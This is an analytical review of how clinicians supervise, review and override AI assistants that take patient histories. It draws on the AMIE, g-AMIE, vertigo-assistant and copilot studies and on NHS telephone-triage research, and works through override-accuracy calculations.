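In the trials by Qazi and colleagues, the physicians had a written case to check the advice against. When an assistant chooses the questions, its mistakes also determine which facts the doctor has. The review of medical education notes that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, which suggests the bias could be worse here. But a doctor who watches the interview sees each question as it comes and has several chances to object. Which effect is stronger is unknown, because none of these trials tested what happens when a bad question is deliberately added or a good one removed.

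The nearest evidence comes from *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations by voice with simulated patients. In some, a program listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The doctors' first three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of cases with the program, compared with 62.3% with neither the program nor reference materials. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the program.

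The program also ran in the background when the doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could tell how often doctors made the same mistake on their own. When the program's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of doctors who could see it put a matching diagnosis first, but so did 38.8% of those who couldn't. Much of the agreement with wrong advice was therefore not automation bias. The remaining 17 percentage points might be, but the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors also led these interviews, which they would not do with an assistant that questions the patient.

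Timing may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before making their own judgment. An assistant that interviews the patient first creates this order. A clinician could reverse it by reading the opening complaint and writing down what she would ask before looking at the assistant's list.

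### The case for leaving the sequence alone

Doctors also leave out questions, and a fixed protocol such as the PERC rule or NHS Pathways protects against this. Replacing one of its questions on a hunch removes a safeguard.

Kesmen and colleagues provide some evidence for a set method. They compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree that chose questions by expected information gain about the whole set of conditions, using patients with one or two respiratory conditions. The tree used fewer questions than GPT-5.6 and gained more information from each. The same classifier also recovered the exact set of conditions more often from the tree's evidence than from GPT-5.6's. The study compared two programs on artificial patients, so it doesn't show that the tree would ask better questions than a doctor.

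Asking about everything isn't safe either. Suppose an assistant asks 20 questions about warning signs, and each produces a false alarm in 5% of healthy patients. If the answers are independent, 64% of healthy patients will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Unnecessary tests do more harm than unnecessary questions. Patients with no fever, a tender chest and normal legs have a 1.1% probability of embolism, so scanning 1,000 of them would find about 11 embolisms. By the harm figures in the previous section, that is a benefit of roughly 5,500 units, but the scanning would also lead to about 24,000 units of harm, mostly from the scans and partly from treating 49 people who have no clot. A doctor who overrides the assistant out of fear of missing something can therefore make the result worse.

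The choice of questions also matters more than the number. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, accuracy on difficult cases rose quickly over the first few turns and then levelled off.

### Signs that a clinician should step in

No study cited here tested which signs should prompt an intervention. The signs below are inferred from the errors those studies found, and a clinician can check them without repeating the interview.

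| Sign | Possible error | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|
| The patient opened with two symptoms, and the assistant followed up only one | Wrong flowchart, or a missed second disease | Ask the urgent questions for the other symptom |
| The leading diagnosis doesn't explain one of the findings | A second disease, or a disease missing from the list | Ask about that finding separately |
| Several questions in a row ask about nearly the same thing | Evidence counted more than once | Ask a question that would separate the leading diagnosis from a dangerous one |
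| The patient's words don't match the recorded answer | Misunderstood answer | Repeat the question in plainer words and correct the record |
| The assistant keeps asking the patient to confirm the same answer | A reply that the assistant can't interpret | Ask the question in person, or record the answer as unknown |
| A dangerous diagnosis is low on the list, but no question has tested it | Questions focused on the first explanation | Check the finding that would most raise its probability |

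The chest-pain interview shows only the last of these signs. Its two answers are correct and consistent, so a clinician who checked the record only for mistakes would let the interview finish.

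## Supervising the interview while it happens

In live supervision, a clinician watches the assistant's interview as it happens and can interrupt it. A clinician watching the chest-pain interview might notice, while there was still time to check, that nobody had looked at the patient's legs. Her options would depend mainly on who was asking the questions. Researchers have tried three arrangements, the first two with real patients.

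| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | What the person in attendance can do | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician watches | Assistant | Halt the chat, comment, correct errors afterwards | One physician for the whole chat and a debrief |
| A nurse relays | Assistant | Read out the questions and type in the answers | One nurse for the whole interview |
| The physician asks | Physician, with suggestions from the assistant | Ask or skip anything | A consultation about 11% longer |

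### A physician watches the assistant

In the Boston trial of Google's AMIE, patients chatted with the system before an urgent-care appointment. The trial ran at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025, and Brodeur and colleagues designed it as a feasibility study without a comparison group. The patients were adults with a single complaint, and the clinic's triage staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care. The researchers excluded patients known to be pregnant and those with a mental health complaint.

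Seven internists shared the work of supervising. The patient shared a computer screen over a video call, and the supervisor followed the chat there with camera and microphone off. Any of four things called for a halt:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
- significant emotional distress related to the exchange with AMIE
- a potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
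- a request from the patient to end the session

The supervisor then debriefed the patient on the same call and corrected any errors, including hallucinations (statements that a language model makes up). The researchers first tried this procedure with ten patients, then paused recruitment to check in the transcripts that the supervision worked, and made no changes to the protocol.

Of the 114 patients who started an interview, 100 completed it. The study lost seven to protocol deviations or technical problems on the patient's side and five to system failures. The other two turned out during the chat to have concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. Screening had missed them because their charts gave a different reason for the visit. Two of the 100 then missed their appointments, leaving 98 patients for most of the results.

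Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output determined the final diagnosis from the patient's chart. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or one very close to it, first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), in the top three in 73 (75%) and in the top seven in 88 (90%).

These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the cases, the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgement without a confirming test, and the clinician who made it may have already read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, although the difference was not statistically significant.

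No supervisor halted a chat, but it is less clear how often they spoke up. The preprint of March 2026 lists three occasions when a supervisor did so, during or at the end of a chat. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as a future one.

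*The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026, and Schaekermann (2026) announced it on Google's blog in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Press coverage of that version gives higher counts. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination and clinical clarification in five cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports "as many as six" corrections and additions.

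Both versions evidently report the same hallucination, because Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026) describes it as a past date given as a future one. The total of six therefore consists of this correction and five clarifications, provided that no chat had both. The preprint reports the correction and two clarifications.

Neither the preprint nor the press coverage explains the other three cases, but a broader definition may account for them. In Portfolio's example, a supervisor added an explanation after AMIE had mentioned cancer as a possibility, which fits neither of the preprint's two clarifications. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* says supervisors supplied missing clinical information in all five cases. Depending on the count, supervisors added something in roughly 3% to 6% of the interviews.

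### What zero stops in 100 interviews can show

A run of 100 interviews without a halt is compatible with a true halt rate of up to about 3%. At a rate of 3%, 100 interviews in a row without a halt would still occur about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). The clinic had 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, and 3% of those would be just over 40 halted interviews.

The researchers also changed the language model halfway through, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 interviews because replies had become slow. With no halts in 50 interviews, the true halt rate for either model alone could still be as high as about 6%.

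These limits hold only for similar patients in similar conditions. The patients knew a doctor was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues think this probably kept some of them from challenging AMIE with material from the internet. Such challenges can change how a language model behaves. None of the patients went on to emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would send a real patient there in time.

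The calculation also assumes that a supervisor notices every interview that should be stopped. If supervisors noticed only half of them, the 3% limit would become 6%. The study did not measure what share supervisors noticed. Researchers could measure it by planting errors in chats with actors, as the trials of automation bias planted errors in written advice.

Halts are a poor measure of how good the questions are. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses left out the final diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases, and the supervisors halted none of those interviews. Physicians who later rated the transcripts found the past medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. The supervisors were not at fault, since they could not know the final diagnosis, and an inadequate family history is no reason to interrupt a patient.

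The chest-pain interview would pass in the same way. The criterion about clinical harm would cover the failure to examine the legs only if the supervisor thought of the legs herself, and even then she might reasonably wait until the debrief to raise it.

The supervisor who asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency did something close to this, adding questions without halting the interview. But the answers also have to reach the clinician who sees the patient. The transcript and summary covered only the chat, so a finding that came up only in the debrief could be lost unless somebody passed it on.

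A supervisor who thinks an interview is going wrong can't count on the assistant to recover. Brodeur and colleagues tracked AMIE's internal list of diagnoses from turn to turn, using a language model to check each list against the final diagnosis. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not it was heading for the right answer, so an observer could not judge from its rising confidence whether an interview was on track. The successful interviews had much better lists from the first turn and improved with further questions, while the unsuccessful ones did not improve. An unsuccessful interview would probably have needed different questions to recover, but the supervisor could not substitute them during the chat.

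The appointment was the next chance to ask what AMIE had missed. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of these they reported that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. This was partly because research staff had to move each transcript to secure storage and then email it. The clinicians therefore began those 16 visits without having seen the possible diagnoses that AMIE had shown their patients.

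In the other 44 surveys, clinicians said the material helped them prepare in 33 cases and had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. One clinician rated it somewhat harmful because they were concerned that the mention of lymphoma had made the patient anxious, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. That chat had also finished without being stopped.

### A nurse reads out the questions

A nurse who relays the questions is closer to the patient than AMIE's supervisors were, but has less freedom. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, tested an assistant for vertigo and dizziness at five hospitals in China in spring 2025. The assistant ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 on the hospitals' own servers and asked one question at a time. The nurse read each question to the patient from a tablet and typed in the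 reply.

The nurse had to read the questions as worded. She could not interpret, suggest or summarise answers, and she had to enter contradictory answers as given. She could leave out only details that did not affect the content, such as filler words and self-corrections. These rules keep the nurse's own clinical knowledge out of the record, so that the diagnosis depends on the assistant's questions and the patient's answers. They also prevent useful overrides, such as putting a misunderstood question in plainer words or entering something the nurse notices that the assistant hasn't asked about.

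The nurse still has to use some judgement. If a patient says that the spinning lasts "an hour, no, a minute", the nurse may enter only the minute. That choice matters because the length of an attack is one of the main clues to the cause of vertigo. Lu and colleagues did not audit the typed answers, and they attribute the results to the nurse and the assistant together.

The assistant's diagnosis matched the specialist's in 140 of 176 patients, or 79.5% (95% confidence interval 72.8 to 85.2%).

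| Specialist's diagnosis | Patients | Assistant agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (short spells set off by moving the head) | 44 | 97.7% |
| Ménière disease (an inner-ear disorder that also affects hearing) | 30 | 90.0% |
| Vestibular migraine | 45 | 71.1% |
| Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (long-lasting unsteadiness) | 28 | 67.9% |
| All others | 29 | 65.5% |

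The comparison is cleaner than AMIE's in one respect, because the specialists made their diagnoses without seeing the assistant's. They could also examine the patient and order tests, while the assistant had only the history, so a perfect match was unlikely. The conditions with the lowest agreement may be those that need more than the history to diagnose.

The 79.5% agreement leaves out some visits that would count in practice. The researchers excluded 14 patients whose diagnosis the specialist could not settle, and these are presumably among the hardest. They excluded another 16 visits for operational reasons. In five, the session record was lost, and in the other 11, somebody had entered more than one patient's conversation into the same session. The assistant would then combine different people's symptoms, which is unlikely to happen when a patient types alone at home. Counting all 16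 as failures lowers the agreement to 72.9% (140 of 192).

Lu and colleagues also gave fixed written histories to ten language models and five senior specialists, with no follow-up questions allowed. The best models were right in 69.6% of 227 cases and the specialists' majority vote in 63.9%. The figure from the clinics was higher, possibly because follow-up questions help, but the two sets of patients are too different to tell. The written histories included 89 simulated cases, which the researchers had added to cover more of the rarer disorders.

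### The physician asks and the assistant suggests

In the simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues described in the previous section, the doctor asked the questions and could use, ignore or override anything the program displayed, including its suggested questions. The program, the Medsys AI-Clinical Assistant, comes from the Madrid company Medsys AI, which supplied the licence for the study and appears among the authors' affiliations.

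The program raised by 12.3 percentage points the share of consultations in which the doctors' first three diagnoses included the correct one. The 95% confidence interval was 2.7 to 22.6, so the benefit could be small. The doctors also put the correct diagnosis first more often (57.0% against 47.8%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

Consultations with the program took 10.7% longer on average. A gain of 12.3 points is one additional correct list for about every eight consultations, so each additional correct list required extra time equal to 0.87 of a consultation (8.1 × 0.107), a little less than seeing one more patient. That seems worthwhile for cases like these, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. In ordinary practice, where many diagnoses are easier, the same delay would probably gain less. Doctors who can look things up, which the comparison group could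 not do, might also need the program less.

The study's outcomes did not include how many of the program's suggestions doctors ignored or how many of its suggested questions they asked. When the program's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it still put a different diagnosis first in about 44% of consultations. This figure doesn't show whether they asked the program's questions and disagreed with its conclusion or ignored its questions altogether. Of the three studies, only this one let anyone replace a question during the interview, so how often clinicians do this remains unknown.

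### What live supervision costs in staff time

Brodeur and colleagues call their form of supervision resource intensive but don't say how many minutes it took. Each patient needed a physician for the set-up, the chat and the debrief. If that took half an hour per patient (an assumed figure, for illustration), the 100 completed interviews took 50 hours of physicians' time, and the three to six remarks amount to one for every 8 to 17 of those hours.

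An interview before the appointment can save the clinician time, but the saving would have to be large to offset the time spent supervising the interview. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that took histories from patients before specialist visits at two centers in China. The physician's consultation averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes without PreA. Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. If a physician had watched every chat, the centers would have lost about 2.2 minutes of physicians' time per patient instead of saving 1.3.

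Five of AMIE's seven supervisors gave interviews about the work. They said the start of each session was the hardest part, because patients had to log in and allow access to the microphone and screen, and some needed help at every step. Once the chat began, the supervisors mostly observed. Older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. The supervisors thought AMIE was thorough and compared it to a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. They had reservations about how it would handle urgent cases and anxious patients, and they warned that patients and clinicians might rely on it too much.

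An assistant could set up the video call and bring in the doctor when the chat begins. Screen-sharing required a laptop or desktop computer, so patients who had only a phone couldn't take part. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits during the study, but only 39% of participants were known to be 50 or older. Older patients, who take the longest to supervise, were therefore underrepresented, and a clinic that supervised everyone would need more time per patient than this study did.

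Another way to save time, which no study described here has tried, is to have one physician watch several chats at once. If she follows five and 3% of interviews need a halt, two or more would need her in fewer than 1% of such groups, so the arrangement might be adequate for halting chats. It would be much less suitable for improving the questions, because she would have to keep five histories in mind to notice what each assistant had not asked.

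The supervisor can also respond with a short delay. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan, for which a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. The physician doesn't have to watch continuously, but a patient may act on a wrong reply before the physician rates it. The delay matters less if the assistant only takes the history and leaves the diagnosis to a physician who reads the record later, as in g-AMIE, a version of AMIE.

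## Reviewing the interview after it has ended

g-AMIE (short for guardrailed AMIE) questions the patient with no doctor watching, and the patient hears no diagnosis until a physician has read the case and approved a reply. This is asynchronous review, in which a clinician examines, edits and approves the assistant's work after the interview has ended. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the system and a test of it with actors. With this arrangement, the chest-pain patient might answer the questions in the evening and a physician might read them the next morning. She could see that nobody had asked about the legs, but the patient would no longer be there to answer.

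### How g-AMIE prepares a case

g-AMIE may not give individual medical advice. Vedadi and colleagues define this as a diagnosis for the particular patient or a recommendation about what that patient should do, such as having a test or taking a drug. The interview has three phases. g-AMIE takes a general history until it has enough for a first differential diagnosis, and then asks questions that should separate the diagnoses on the list. Finally, it summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it, add to it or ask questions.

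A second agent checks every message before the patient sees it. If it finds advice, it rewrites the message, making at most three attempts. The researchers tested this check on conversations from an earlier AMIE study, which three medical students had labelled turn by turn, and it matched the labels 96% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the check's accuracy, because the labels came from the two students who agreed most. Agreement among all three was 80%, so people also disagree about what counts as advice. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful.

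Another agent then writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements, examination findings and test results), Assessment (the differential, with reasons) and Plan (the next steps). The agent writes the first two parts from the transcript, then uses both the transcript and those parts to write the other two. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient in plain language. An early mistake can therefore affect everything that follows. In one case, the agent missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely in the assessment.

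### The review screen

Ten outpatient physicians, with 6 to more than 30 years of experience, helped design the screen on which the reviewer reads the case. In a one-hour video call, each described how they use patient records to make decisions, then spent 20 minutes sketching a screen for an assistant that would consult them much as a resident might by text message. All ten preferred the SOAP format, which they knew from their training. They also wanted to be able to edit every part of the note and to see the full transcript, so that they could check the note against the patient's own words.

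The finished screen has the main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript. She then sends either the message, edited or unedited, or a fixed alternative that asks the patient for another consultation.

Unlike in a Bayesian program, correcting one part of the note does not update the rest. A doctor who changes "no fever" to "fever" has to work out how that affects the assessment, the plan and the message, and edit each of them herself.

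### A test with 60 simulated cases

An organisation that prepares clinical examinations wrote 60 scenarios for the study. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects a physician assistant to diagnose or manage independently, and the other half did not. An actor played each scenario three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Median experience was 4.5 years for the 20 early-career physicians, 8 years for the 10 nurse practitioners and 6 years for the 10 physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and message.

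Twenty other physicians, with a median of 12 years of experience, reviewed the cases. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient's outcome. Another 19 physicians then used an answer key for each scenario to rate the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions. Stutz and Harris (2025) explain in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the actors, reviewers and raters did not know who had conducted each interview. The blinding may have been imperfect, since g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

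| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flags covered in the interview | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Interviews that kept to the ban on advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Note and message sufficient for later care | 80.0% | 75.0% | 53.3% |

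(A language model scored the first diagnoses against the answer key. Physicians provided the other ratings.)

A red flag is a finding that points to a dangerous condition and should be asked about even when it is unlikely. Each scenario had a list of ten, so g-AMIE missed between three and four on average. It is hard to know how serious this is. Vedadi and colleagues argue that the lists were deliberately broad and that even a very good clinician would not cover most of the items. But they call the same items critical questions that a clinician must ask in their description of the automated scoring. The difference between the groups is easier to interpret than the 64.2%, because all three were assessed on the same lists.

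Even so, the study does not show that g-AMIE takes better histories than clinicians do in practice. None of the clinicians had trained for this way of working. Physicians learn to connect each question to a possible diagnosis and normally give advice as they go, so the ban on advice may have disrupted their interviews. Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities and warn against using the results to compare the professions. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

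g-AMIE's notes also contained statements that the interview did not support. The researchers put the rate of such errors at 12.5%, compared with 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 21% for the early-career physicians. g-AMIE did worst on the Objective part of the note, which it often left empty although the actors could report measurements such as temperature and pulse if asked.

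### What the reviewers' edits changed

The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they read across all three groups, and half of g-AMIE's plans. They often added a test or a more urgent level of care, and they shortened g-AMIE's notes.

These edits rarely improved the diagnosis. Of g-AMIE's 60 scenarios, the differential was rated better after editing in 4 (6.7%), worse in 13 (21.7%) and the same in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. Edits improved the clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 16.7% of scenarios for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 20% for the early-career physicians.

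In this study, a physician who changed g-AMIE's differential was more likely to make it worse than better. This is a serious concern for a design that relies on the reviewer to make the assistant safe.

The raters compared the list of diagnoses with the answer key and rated it on a five-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate, so the ratings don't reflect edits that leave the list unchanged. For example, if a reviewer of the chest-pain interview added "go to hospital immediately if one leg is swollen" to the message, that edit could save the patient's life, but the case would still count among the 93.3%. The same would often be true if the reviewer removed a false statement from the history.

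There was also less room to improve g-AMIE's lists. Its first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, and the full list contained the correct diagnosis in 91.7%. Editing cannot raise the rating of a list that already has the highest one, and some ratings will fall just because raters are inconsistent. Vedadi and colleagues mention this effect, regression towards the mean, as a possible reason why edits seemed to harm the best notes and help the weaker ones. The raters also had the answer key, while the reviewers had only the transcript and the note, so a reviewer who added a sensible alternative that was missing from the key might get no credit for it.

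Ratings beyond the diagnosis were mixed. Edits tended to improve g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations but worsen its choice of tests, and they did not significantly improve the management plan as a whole. The raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's scenarios. In 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had either missed a necessary edit or changed a message that was better as it stood.

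The scale for overall quality roughly shows how many errors the reviewers caught. A "fair" rating meant that the reviewer corrected a clinically significant error. "Poor" meant that the reviewer left such an error uncorrected or made the wrong decision, and "very poor" meant significant errors at every stage. For g-AMIE, 20% of scenarios were rated poor or very poor. If the 68.3% that the paper reports as favourable were all good or excellent, the remaining 11.7% were fair. In that case, 19 scenarios had a significant error, and the reviewers corrected it in 7 of them.

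The reviewers caught some errors before they reached the patient, but apparently fewer than half. Reading the cases themselves, Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected invented statements, so the errors they missed were probably of other kinds, such as a missing test or a failure to have the patient seen in person. Training might help, since the reviewers had only general instructions, but the study can't show how much because it had no group of trained reviewers.

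### How much physician time it saves

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in the earlier AMIE study by Tu and colleagues. The patient doesn't have to be online during the review, so a physician can read several cases in a quiet hour.

Follow-up consultations reduce the saving. Reviewers asked for a follow-up consultation in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 scenarios. If each took as long as a full consultation, the average time per patient would rise from 60% to about 67% of a consultation, and the saving would fall from 40% to about 33%. The times also come from two separate studies, and physicians in the earlier one had to type everything. Spoken consultations may be quicker, and review would then save less time.

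g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because of the longer notes. Seven of the reviewers gave interviews afterwards and described the editing as mentally demanding. They felt that they were writing for the patient, for other clinicians and for billing staff at the same time. They asked for bullet points in place of g-AMIE's long paragraphs, and for the screen to state whether the patient was in primary care or an emergency department. Still, reviewers rated the experience as fair or better in 80% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 75% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 65% for the early-career physicians.

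The 20 reviewers handled 180 cases, an average of nine each. Their attention might well decline over hundreds of cases, especially if nearly all the drafts looked acceptable. A physician in a hurry could also read only the note instead of the transcript, and would then miss any error introduced in the note.

### What the reviewer can't repair

A reviewer sees only what the interview brought out. In one published case, a 47-year-old woman had a burning pain in her stomach. After g-AMIE summarised the interview and asked whether it had missed anything, she said that she had vomited twice the previous week and that the vomit seemed to contain coffee grounds, which is a sign of bleeding in the stomach or nearby. The reviewer learned of this only because she thought it was worth mentioning, as g-AMIE had not asked about it.

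In the same scenario, the clinician from the nurse practitioner and physician assistant group asked directly about blood in the stool or vomit. The patient then also reported black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. g-AMIE had asked in general terms about changes in her bowel movements, but its summary does not mention black stools. The physician who reviewed g-AMIE's interview could not have found the symptom by reading more carefully.

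She could have found it by asking, but the screen only let her do so by rejecting the draft and requesting another text consultation. Reviewers said in the interviews that they wanted more choices, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance. Vedadi and colleagues accept that reviewers might have decided differently with such options. The 93.3% approval rate may therefore partly reflect how inconvenient the alternative was.

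A reviewer also has to notice for herself what is missing, because the screen shows the questions that g-AMIE asked but not the red flags it left out. The raters sometimes thought that a reviewer had approved a message when she should have asked for more information. The paper's main results report this in 6.7% of g-AMIE's scenarios, but its appendix mentions only one scenario. Either figure is low compared with the share of red flags that g-AMIE missed, which fits the researchers' view that many of them were not essential.

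Sometimes the reviewer can turn an unasked question into an instruction. In the stomach case, she told the patient to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, especially with blood in the vomit or stools. A reviewer could do the same with the swollen leg. But this works only if the patient reads the message in time, makes the observation and judges it correctly.

The delay matters most in an emergency. When the patient described the coffee grounds, g-AMIE replied that this was important and could be a sign of something significant. It then told her that a doctor would review the conversation and that she would receive instructions by email. Its rules forbid recommendations, so it could not tell her to go to hospital. With real patients, somebody would have to review such a case within minutes, or the rules would need an exception for emergencies. The study measured how long each review took,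 but its patients were actors, so the wait did not put them in danger.

A follow-up consultation can add a missing answer, but it cannot change the questions already asked. If g-AMIE spent its second phase distinguishing between kinds of muscle pain, the reviewer receives a detailed history of muscle pain and would need several new questions to investigate a clot properly.

### Tests outside the simulation

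The 60 scenarios had known answers and did not represent the mix of patients in an ordinary practice. The Boston study of AMIE had real patients but used live supervision, so it did not test this design.

Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care with the American healthcare provider Included Health. Google Research's announcement, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, mentions asynchronous oversight as part of the earlier research but has no results on whether reviewers catch errors in real interviews.

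Google DeepMind's newer "AI co-clinician" talks to patients by audio and video under a doctor's authority. As in g-AMIE, one agent speaks to the patient while another checks that it stays within safe limits. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that experienced doctors were better than the system at identifying critical warning signs in a simulation with 120 visits. g-AMIE did better on red flags than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced physicians, but that lead may not hold against the more experienced doctors who would review its work.

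Vedadi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement already in commercial use at K Health, an online clinic. A chatbot takes the first history and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and a licensed clinician reviews the transcript and also talks to the patient. The clinician can ask what the chatbot left out, but the conversation takes up some of the time that g-AMIE is designed to save.

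## Whether clinicians' overrides make diagnoses better

A clinician who overrides a wrong result may put it right, and one who overrides a right result may spoil it. The effect on accuracy is the difference between the two:

Net gain = (share of cases the assistant has wrong × chance of an override × chance that the correction is right) − (share it has right × chance of an override × chance that the override spoils the result)

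The two chances of an override are separate numbers, since a good clinician overrides wrong results more often than right ones.

Suppose an assistant is right in 80% of cases. A clinician overrides half of its errors and corrects 60% of those, which raises accuracy by 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 6.0 percentage points. She also overrides 10% of its correct results and gets 80% of those wrong, which lowers accuracy by 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 6.4 points. Overall, accuracy falls by 0.4 points even though she is five times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one, because the assistant produces four times as many right results as wrong ones.

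The same clinician would be more useful with a worse assistant.

| Assistant is right in | Errors she corrects | Right results she spoils | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of cases | 12.0 points | 4.8 points | +7.2 points |
| 70% | 9.0 | 5.6 | +3.4 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 7.2 | −4.2 |

With the 80% assistant, she would gain more by overriding fewer correct results than by overriding more errors. If she overrode 5% of the correct results instead of 10%, the net would rise to +2.8 points. If she kept that rate at 10% but overrode 60% of the errors, the net would rise only to +0.8.

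The mammography experiment described earlier provides real numbers for the formula. The most experienced radiologists were right in 45.5% of cases where the suggestion was wrong and wrong in 17.7% of cases where it was correct, so they would be more accurate than any product that is right less than 72% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the break-even point was 49%.

A hospital can calculate the net gain from overrides by checking only the overridden cases, because the other cases don't change the result. In the example, the clinician overrides 18 of every 100 cases. About 6 of those overrides help, 6 do harm, and the rest replace one wrong answer with another or leave a right answer right. The hospital needs the true diagnosis for each of the 18 to calculate the gain, and it still wouldn't know about the 10 errors that the clinician let through.

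When a clinician rejects the assistant's conclusion, researchers can compare the two diagnoses because both are on record. They can't make the same comparison for a replaced question, because nobody knows how the patient would have answered the original question or what the assistant would have asked next. Researchers would have to assign patients at random to interviews with and without overrides, or run both versions on the same simulated patient.

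### Nurses and telephone triage software

The longest experience with overriding scripted questions comes from telephone triage. For *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct* (2004), O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues interviewed 24 nurses in 2000 at 12 sites of NHS Direct, the advice line that then served England and Wales. The sites used three programs. Two recommended where the caller should go, and the third prompted questions without imposing a recommendation.

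The nurses said they usually agreed with the software. When they disagreed, they could send the caller to a more urgent service ("upgrading") or a less urgent one ("downgrading"). They overrode it mainly because it couldn't take account of something they knew, such as the patient's medical history or how long the problem had lasted. They also listened to how callers spoke, since some exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down. One nurse described a caller with chest pain who said, when questioned further, that it had started after eating a banana and lying down.

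Nearly all the clinicians still wanted the software. They relied on it most for problems outside their own experience, which is sensible if their corrections are less likely to be right there. One nurse said that in very busy periods, when many calls were similar, she lost concentration and went "through the motions". She would then override the software less often for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

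Some sites prohibited downgrading, but as nurses learned the software, they could choose the guideline and the route through it that would lead to the recommendation they wanted. One nurse spoke of "somehow making the guideline work for you". The record then showed no difference between the nurse's decision and the software's recommendation.

Such hidden overrides make any count of overrides too low, and the software gets credit for the nurse's judgement. They can also make the record unreliable. In the chest-pain case, a doctor who wanted a scan could raise the probability of embolism from 1.8% to 12.8% by entering a swollen leg without looking at it. Everyone who read the record later would believe the leg was swollen. An open override is safer because it leaves the recorded findings accurate.

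Interviews can't show how often nurses overrode the software or what happened to the patients. In *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses*, O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues (2007) matched 231,112 calls to NHS 24, Scotland's telephone health advice service, to the 211 nurses who took them over six months. All the nurses used decision support software. They advised 16% of callers to look after themselves, but the proportion varied threefold between the top and bottom tenths of nurses. The service allocated calls in sequence to whoever was on duty, so differences between callers probably explain little of this variation.

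In the accompanying questionnaire, 62% of these nurses disagreed that it was best to avoid overriding the algorithms unless absolutely necessary, and 77% said intuition played an important role in their decisions. Those who disagreed with avoiding overrides tended to send more callers to self-care, but the comparison group was tiny (only four nurses strongly agreed). Overall, the researchers found no convincing link between nurses' attitudes to risk and their decisions.

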